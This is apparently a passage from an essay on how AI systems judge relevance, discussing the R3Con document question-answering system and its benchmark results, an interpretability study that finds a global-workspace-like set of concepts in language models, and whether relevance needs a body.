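The differentiable neural computer of 2016 was an early network with an explicit memory. As Shea explains, it put each new episode into fresh storage, so learning something new did not immediately disturb what it had already learned. It proved hard to scale up to problems whose inputs contain many numbers, but the idea led to other systems, some of which replay stored experiences to train the network further. For example, given the pairs "hat" and "dog", and "dog" and "key", such a system can learn to connect "hat" with "key" although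 the two never appeared together. This could help a system find distant connections, but chains like this link most things to most others, and few of them matter.

Current systems often keep their memory as text, outside the network. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, used the theory of relevance realization to design such a system, called R3Con, which answers questions about large collections of documents. From the theory they took the idea that what is relevant depends on the task and changes as one learns more. R3Con works in four steps:

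1. A language model reads each document and summarizes what it contributes to the question.
2. The model reads every document again and writes a new summary, this time with the earlier summaries of all the other documents in view.
3. It chooses a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and goes back to the documents to fill it in.
4. It writes and runs computer code to examine the result, and answers the question.

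The researchers illustrate this with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. They asked how many people Dracula killed on his way to England and during his stay there. A ship's captain writes in his log that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. Neither document alone establishes that the captain died, so a system that summarizes the log only once may leave out his plan. R3Con identified all 13 victims, while nine other systems failed on the deaths aboard the ship. R3Con's language model had probably learned the plot in training, but most of the other systems used the same model and still failed.

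The table compares R3Con with two reduced versions and with the best other system that used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. CorpusQA and Loong are sets of questions that require information from many documents. The figures are the percentages of answers that another language model marked correct.

| System | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| R3Con without the summaries | 52.6 | 24.0 |
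| R3Con without the structured data | 63.2 | 33.0 |
| Best other system with the same model | 50.8 | 29.0 |

The network and its training stayed the same, so the improvement came from how the software used the network. R3Con is also a hybrid of the kind Marcus proposed, since the network fills in tables and a program then works on them. The structured data added 4 to 7 points, and the summaries, in which the network judges what is relevant, added 13 to 18. This fits the earlier suspicion that symbols make reasoning more reliable but that the network still has to judge what is relevant.

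R3Con had almost no advantage on legal cases, where it scored 24.29 per cent and a simpler coding agent scored 24.26. On CorpusQA, Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, scored 70 per cent using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, and no special method for organizing the documents. R3Con scored only slightly higher, at 71 per cent, but cost $439 compared with $1,625 for Claude Code. Good software may therefore make up for a weaker model without giving it an ability that stronger models lack.

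R3Con also reads every document in full three times, which is feasible for a few hundred documents but not for everything a person knows. Its success also does not refute Jaeger and colleagues' claim about undefined problems, because someone gives it a well-defined question and a finite set of documents.

### A workspace that nobody built in

Shanahan and Baars proposed that a shared workspace could bring relevant information to many specialist processes. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar had developed in ordinary language models. They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

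The researchers calculated how a slight change in a token's vector at one layer, *h*, would change the last layer's vectors, both for that token and for later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a grid of numbers, *J*, for each layer. They could then translate any *h* into a ranking of words:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and *W* is the grid that the model normally uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a grid like *J*. The averaging matters because a pattern might push the model towards a word in one sentence by accident. If it does so across many different texts, it more plausibly stands for the concept.

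Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, swapping the concept produced the answer that fit the new one 70 per cent of the time.

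Many processes seem to use the same patterns. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may miss its representation of them, since the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

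The contents of this workspace depend on the task. In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued the passage, it broke its lines in the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model had the information in both cases but put it into the workspace only when the question required it. This is a simple form of selecting what is relevant, although what to select was clear from the question.

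The researchers also removed the ten strongest patterns at each position. The model could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but removing the patterns across enough layers reduced its accuracy on problems with an unspoken step almost to zero. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps contained information that the workspace would otherwise have to hold.

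In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, point out that nobody designed the model to have a workspace or trained it to form one. They say the separation appears because it is "functionally useful for flexible planning". If they are right, developers can get some of the benefits of a workspace without building one in. A purpose-built workspace might still work more reliably, but these experiments did not compare the two.

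It is also uncertain how closely the model's workspace matches the theory. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found separate specialist processes that compete for entry, and information in a transformer passes through the layers once instead of circulating as it does in the brain. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection of commentaries, accept that the model has a privileged set of concepts but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single, unified workspace, since different concepts might become available through unrelated mechanisms. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory but has no strong view on whether it resembles the theory's workspace.

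Nanda points out that a model collects facts at a name such as "Michael Jordan" before it has any sign of which one it will need. A model can therefore fetch first and judge relevance afterwards, the order Horgan and Tienson objected to, as long as the name limits how much it fetches. This doesn't explain how a model could find a relevant fact stored under a quite different name, which was Fodor's concern. Butlin and colleagues note that nobody yet has a detailed account of how information gets into the workspace, and such an account would have to explain this too.

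### Does relevance need a body?

None of these results supports the view that a system needs a body to find what is relevant. The transformer that learned to recombine words had no body, and neither did the language models in R3Con or in Anthropic's experiments. Theologitis and colleagues call their method "enactive", a word that normally describes how a creature makes sense of its world by acting in it, but in R3Con acting means rereading the documents. Dehaene and Naccache cite the model's lack of a body, pleasure, pain and lasting memories of past conversations as reasons for caution about comparing its mind with a human one.

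Dreyfus could reply that people with bodies had already decided what mattered in all of these tests, since they chose the question about the spider and wrote the documents about Dracula. This is a reasonable objection, and a robot that learns by acting in the world would be a better test. But if such a robot did well in an unfamiliar kitchen, its success might come from the data it had collected rather than from acting itself. That data would include things that text seldom records, such as how a wet cup slips. To check, researchers could train a second network of the same design on recordings of everything the robot had sensed and done. If only the robot's own network could cope with a new kitchen, acting would seem to matter.

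Even this would not test Jaeger and colleagues' claim that relevance depends on an organism's need to maintain itself, because a robot can learn to move cups without needing anything from them. To test it, researchers would have to compare robots that must find their own power and avoid damage with otherwise identical robots that people charge and repair.
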